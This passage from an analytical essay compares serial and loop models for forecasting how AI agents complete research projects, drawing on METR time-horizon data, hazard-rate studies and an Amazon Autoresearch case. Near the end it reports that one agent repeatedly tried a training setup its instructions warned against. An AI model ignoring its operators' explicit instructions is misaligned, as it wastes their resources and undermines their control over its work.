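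That is weaker support than it sounds, because only 14 of the 139 projects publish a measured time per round, and none of those produces open-ended work. If the time limits set in the software also count, two projects contradict the rule. The link is still plausible, because slow judgement limits the number of rounds. Six days allow 864 attempts at ten minutes a round, but only three if an expert takes two days to judge each one.

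A language model can judge work in minutes, but someone has to check that its judgments agree with experts' judgments. According to Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, the original AI Scientist included a check that compared its automated reviewer with human ratings of 500 conference papers. The public code of its successor no longer includes this check.

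## Predicting whole projects from component scores

A forecaster who uses the serial model needs one number for each skill. If research loops, a forecast needs more:

- success per visit, or how often a skill works each time the project reaches it
- cost per visit, in time, computing or money
- the destination of failures, meaning the stage to which the project returns
- the effect of history, such as lessons learned or faults that pile up
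- the budget, which limits how many visits the project can afford

A model's success rate each time it reaches a step is different from its success rate per project. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents doing security work, Gemini 2.5 Flash at first seemed poor at reusing the results of its earlier steps, mostly because it had never completed those steps. Someone looking only at how many tasks it finished would have blamed the wrong skill.

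Evaluators can also measure each stage separately by preparing its starting point themselves. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with tasks relevant to whether an AI system could spread by itself. One task, implementing a published paper, had four milestones. Two Gemini 1.0 models each made ten unaided attempts at every milestone, and every attempt failed. Combining the results gave an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in one trial.

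However, Højmark and colleagues (2024) reported that milestone estimates can understate success on the full task. The bound also covers only a single trial. If the true chance of success were 1 in 2,700 per trial, a thousand independent trials would have about a 31% chance of producing at least one success.

Which stage a project returns to after a failed experiment matters most when an early stage is slow. The 31-day project would average 32.5 days if every failed experiment led back to the hypothesis stage, and 28.5 days if every one led back to implementation. But if each visit to the hypothesis stage took ten days instead of one, those averages would be 77.5 and 37.5 days.

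History is harder to measure because it requires records of whole projects, or experiments like the one that restarted agents from the same code without their memories. The process scores in *Beyond Final Scores* cover only part of that history.

Whether a person or an AI agent ranks higher can depend on the budget. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. An agent is the better value only below its horizon, so no single score can rank the two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports the first results, from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers the human cost very uncertain. Two leading contributors said that most of their time went into ideas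 that failed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run and estimated horizons between zero and $3,300.

In a full loop model with k stages, a project can move from each stage to any of the k stages or finish, so the model has k² independent probabilities and k costs. For five skills, that makes 25 probabilities and 5 costs, compared with 5 scores in the serial model. If the probabilities also depend on the previous stage, there are roughly 125 of them.

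### Two agents with the same product

The extra numbers can change the forecast a lot. Agent A's code always works, but only 10% of its experiments finish the project. Agent B's code works half the time, and 20% of its experiments do. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.10 for each agent, so the serial model makes the same forecast for both. Suppose each visit takes as long as it did in the 31-day project, and unsuccessful experiments lead back to the hypothesis and the implementation in the same 5-to-3 ratio.

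| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation works | 100% | 50% |
| Experiment finishes the project | 10% | 20% |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hypothesis visits | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Implementation visits | 10 | 10 |
| Experiment visits | 10 | 5 |
| Average length | 57 days | 38.5 days |
| Finished within 6 days | 10% | 10% |
| Finished within 30 days | 41% | 54% |

Both agents write code ten times on average. Half of B's programs fail before the three-day experiment begins, so B loses less time per failure. B would stay ahead however long each stage took, because it goes through two of the stages fewer times than A and the third equally often. But A would score far higher on a coding test.

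B's advantage depends on catching its faulty programs before running experiments. If those programs ran normally and produced meaningless results, B would have to run an experiment after every implementation. Only 10% of those experiments would finish the project, so B would also take 57 days.

### A constant failure rate

The serial model also makes a prediction about long tasks that existing data can test. METR measures the length of a task by the time that skilled people need for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

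S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the product rule with minutes in place of skills. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, and a failure in any minute ends the task. Setting S to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. The length that an agent completes 80% of the time should therefore be about a third of the length it completes half the time.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
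|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 min | about 70 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 458 min | 76 min | 0.17 |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The Opus 4.5 figures, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, fit the prediction much worse. In January 2026, METR (2026) retested Opus 4.5 on a larger set of tasks and estimated its 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. The Opus 4.6 figures are from an analysis METR (2026) published in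 March, and the unadjusted 80% horizon is calculated from the adjusted one.

METR's fitted curve accounts for part of the gap. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve, lowering the 80% horizon and raising the 50% one. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2. The ratio more than doubled to about 0.22 but stayed below 0.32.

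Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Hamilton (2026) had fitted a curve with an extra parameter that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and found that it fell for every model. Hamilton suggested that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go. If so, that would be evidence for a loop model, in which an early mistake needn't end the project.

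But differences between tasks can produce the same pattern without any recovery. Suppose 40% of tasks are hard and 60% are easy, and an agent's 50% horizon is 30 minutes on the hard tasks and 18 hours on the easy ones. Within each group, the failure rate is constant and every failure is final. Over all the tasks, the 80% horizon is 28 minutes and the 50% horizon is 286 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. Once tasks are a few hours long, the agent fails most of the hard ones, so the remaining successes come from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

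Tasks of similar length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all six of the runs METR usually makes on fewer than 2% of them.

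Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever the ratio is 0.25 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced METR's curve exactly. The curve alone therefore can't show whether the rate falls during a task. Repeated runs can help, because if each task has a constant failure rate, two runs of a task will both succeed as often as one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, both runs should succeed less often than that.

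Zhao found no model for which double successes were clearly rarer. For the five strongest models in METR's original data they were more common, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models differed clearly from a constant failure rate. These tests assume that separate runs are independent and that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need.

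METR's data are therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but they provide little evidence about loops, because an agent can debug and change course within a run and METR records only whether it succeeded in the end. The horizons also may not apply to research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He writes that the horizon at 80% success for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

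### When one pass is enough

The serial model is adequate when a project gets only one attempt, because the loop model then predicts the same chance of success. That happens when a single run uses the whole budget, as the final training run of a very large model might, or when the deadline leaves time for only one pass. It also happens when a step can't be undone, such as a test on hidden data that may be run only once. Agents A and B have the same chance of finishing within six days because each has time for only one attempt.

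The approximation soon becomes inaccurate. In the 31-day project, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 16% to 29%. But the product can still rank agents correctly even when it doesn't predict their success. If two agents get the same number of attempts and neither learns, the one with the higher product is always more likely to succeed. The ranking can be wrong if one agent's attempts cost less, because the same budget then buys it more attempts.

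The cost of an attempt also affects how a team should handle errors. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted Karpathy's Autoresearch to two book recommendation systems at Amazon. One learns which books customers are likely to buy next, and each iteration took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The other sorts books into nested groups, and each iteration took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. An iteration cost about 760 times as much on the first system as on the second.

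In the expensive system, 18% of iterations failed from problems such as crashes and memory limits. The team added a second language model that corrected each training script before it ran. On first use, it fixed 14 faults, one of which would have left an eight-GPU job running on one GPU for more than ten hours. The cheap system ran each change without such a check and restored the previous version if the change failed, which happened in 4 of 21 iterations of one run.

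Chandran and colleagues advise preventing errors when iterations are slow and reacting to errors when iterations are quick. Simple arithmetic supports this. If 18% of runs would fail and a check catches every fault, the check saves an average of 2.7 hours per 15-hour run but only about 5 minutes per 30-minute run. A check that takes ten minutes would therefore save time overall on the long runs but waste it on the short ones.

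The direct evidence is weaker. Both systems came from one company, and Chandran and colleagues call the pattern a two-data-point observation. In the expensive system, the share of customers whose next purchase was among six suggested books rose from 3.79% to 6.90%, but the latter figure was the best of 11 test dates, and the average was 6.18%. The team added its extra agents one at a time during the project, so some of the gain may have come from running more iterations.

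Even the expensive system ran more than 60 iterations, so the serial model doesn't describe the whole project. It fits a single 15-hour run fairly well, because one serious fault in the script can waste the entire run. More history doesn't always improve the odds. The agent in the cheap system tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, even though its instructions included a warning that this didn't work and shouldn't be tried again.

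### Few numbers or many

A forecaster with little data may still do better with a simple model, because each extra probability is another estimate that could be wrong. If two of ten observed experiments finish a project, the estimated finishing rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 56%. The average length of the 31-day project could then be anywhere from 11 to about 240 days. The serial model has the same problem, since its product includes the same uncertain rate and could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

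METR's data give the simple approach some support. In its March analysis, METR compared several curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The best predictions came from a version of the usual curve in which all language models share the same slope and only their horizons differ. For the 20 models in the analysis, this cuts the parameters from 40 to 21.

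By contrast, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a more flexible model predicted better. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian let a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with how long the task takes humans, instead of rising in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI system than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

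The two findings are compatible. METR removed a number it had to estimate separately for each model. Nguyen and Fithian added a curve, and because it seems to be common to all the systems, many more results help determine its shape. For a loop model, this suggests pooling records from many agents to estimate what they have in common, such as where failures usually lead, and estimating only a few numbers for each agent.

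None of these comparisons tests a loop model, because all the curves predict a task's outcome from its length alone, without using the sequence of steps the agent took. A direct test would record every stage of a set of real projects, fit a serial model and a loop model to some of them, and compare how well each model predicts the rest.

Without such records, a forecaster can use a much smaller loop model, which treats each cycle from hypothesis to result as one attempt and needs only the success rate and average time per attempt. Agents A and B both succeed in 10% of attempts, so each needs ten attempts on average. An attempt takes A an average of 5.7 days and B 3.85, so their expected project times are 57 and 38.5 days, the same as in the full calculation. The success rate and average time have to come from attempts within real projects, not from separate skill tests. The forecaster still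 needs the fuller model to estimate how much a project would gain if one skill improved.
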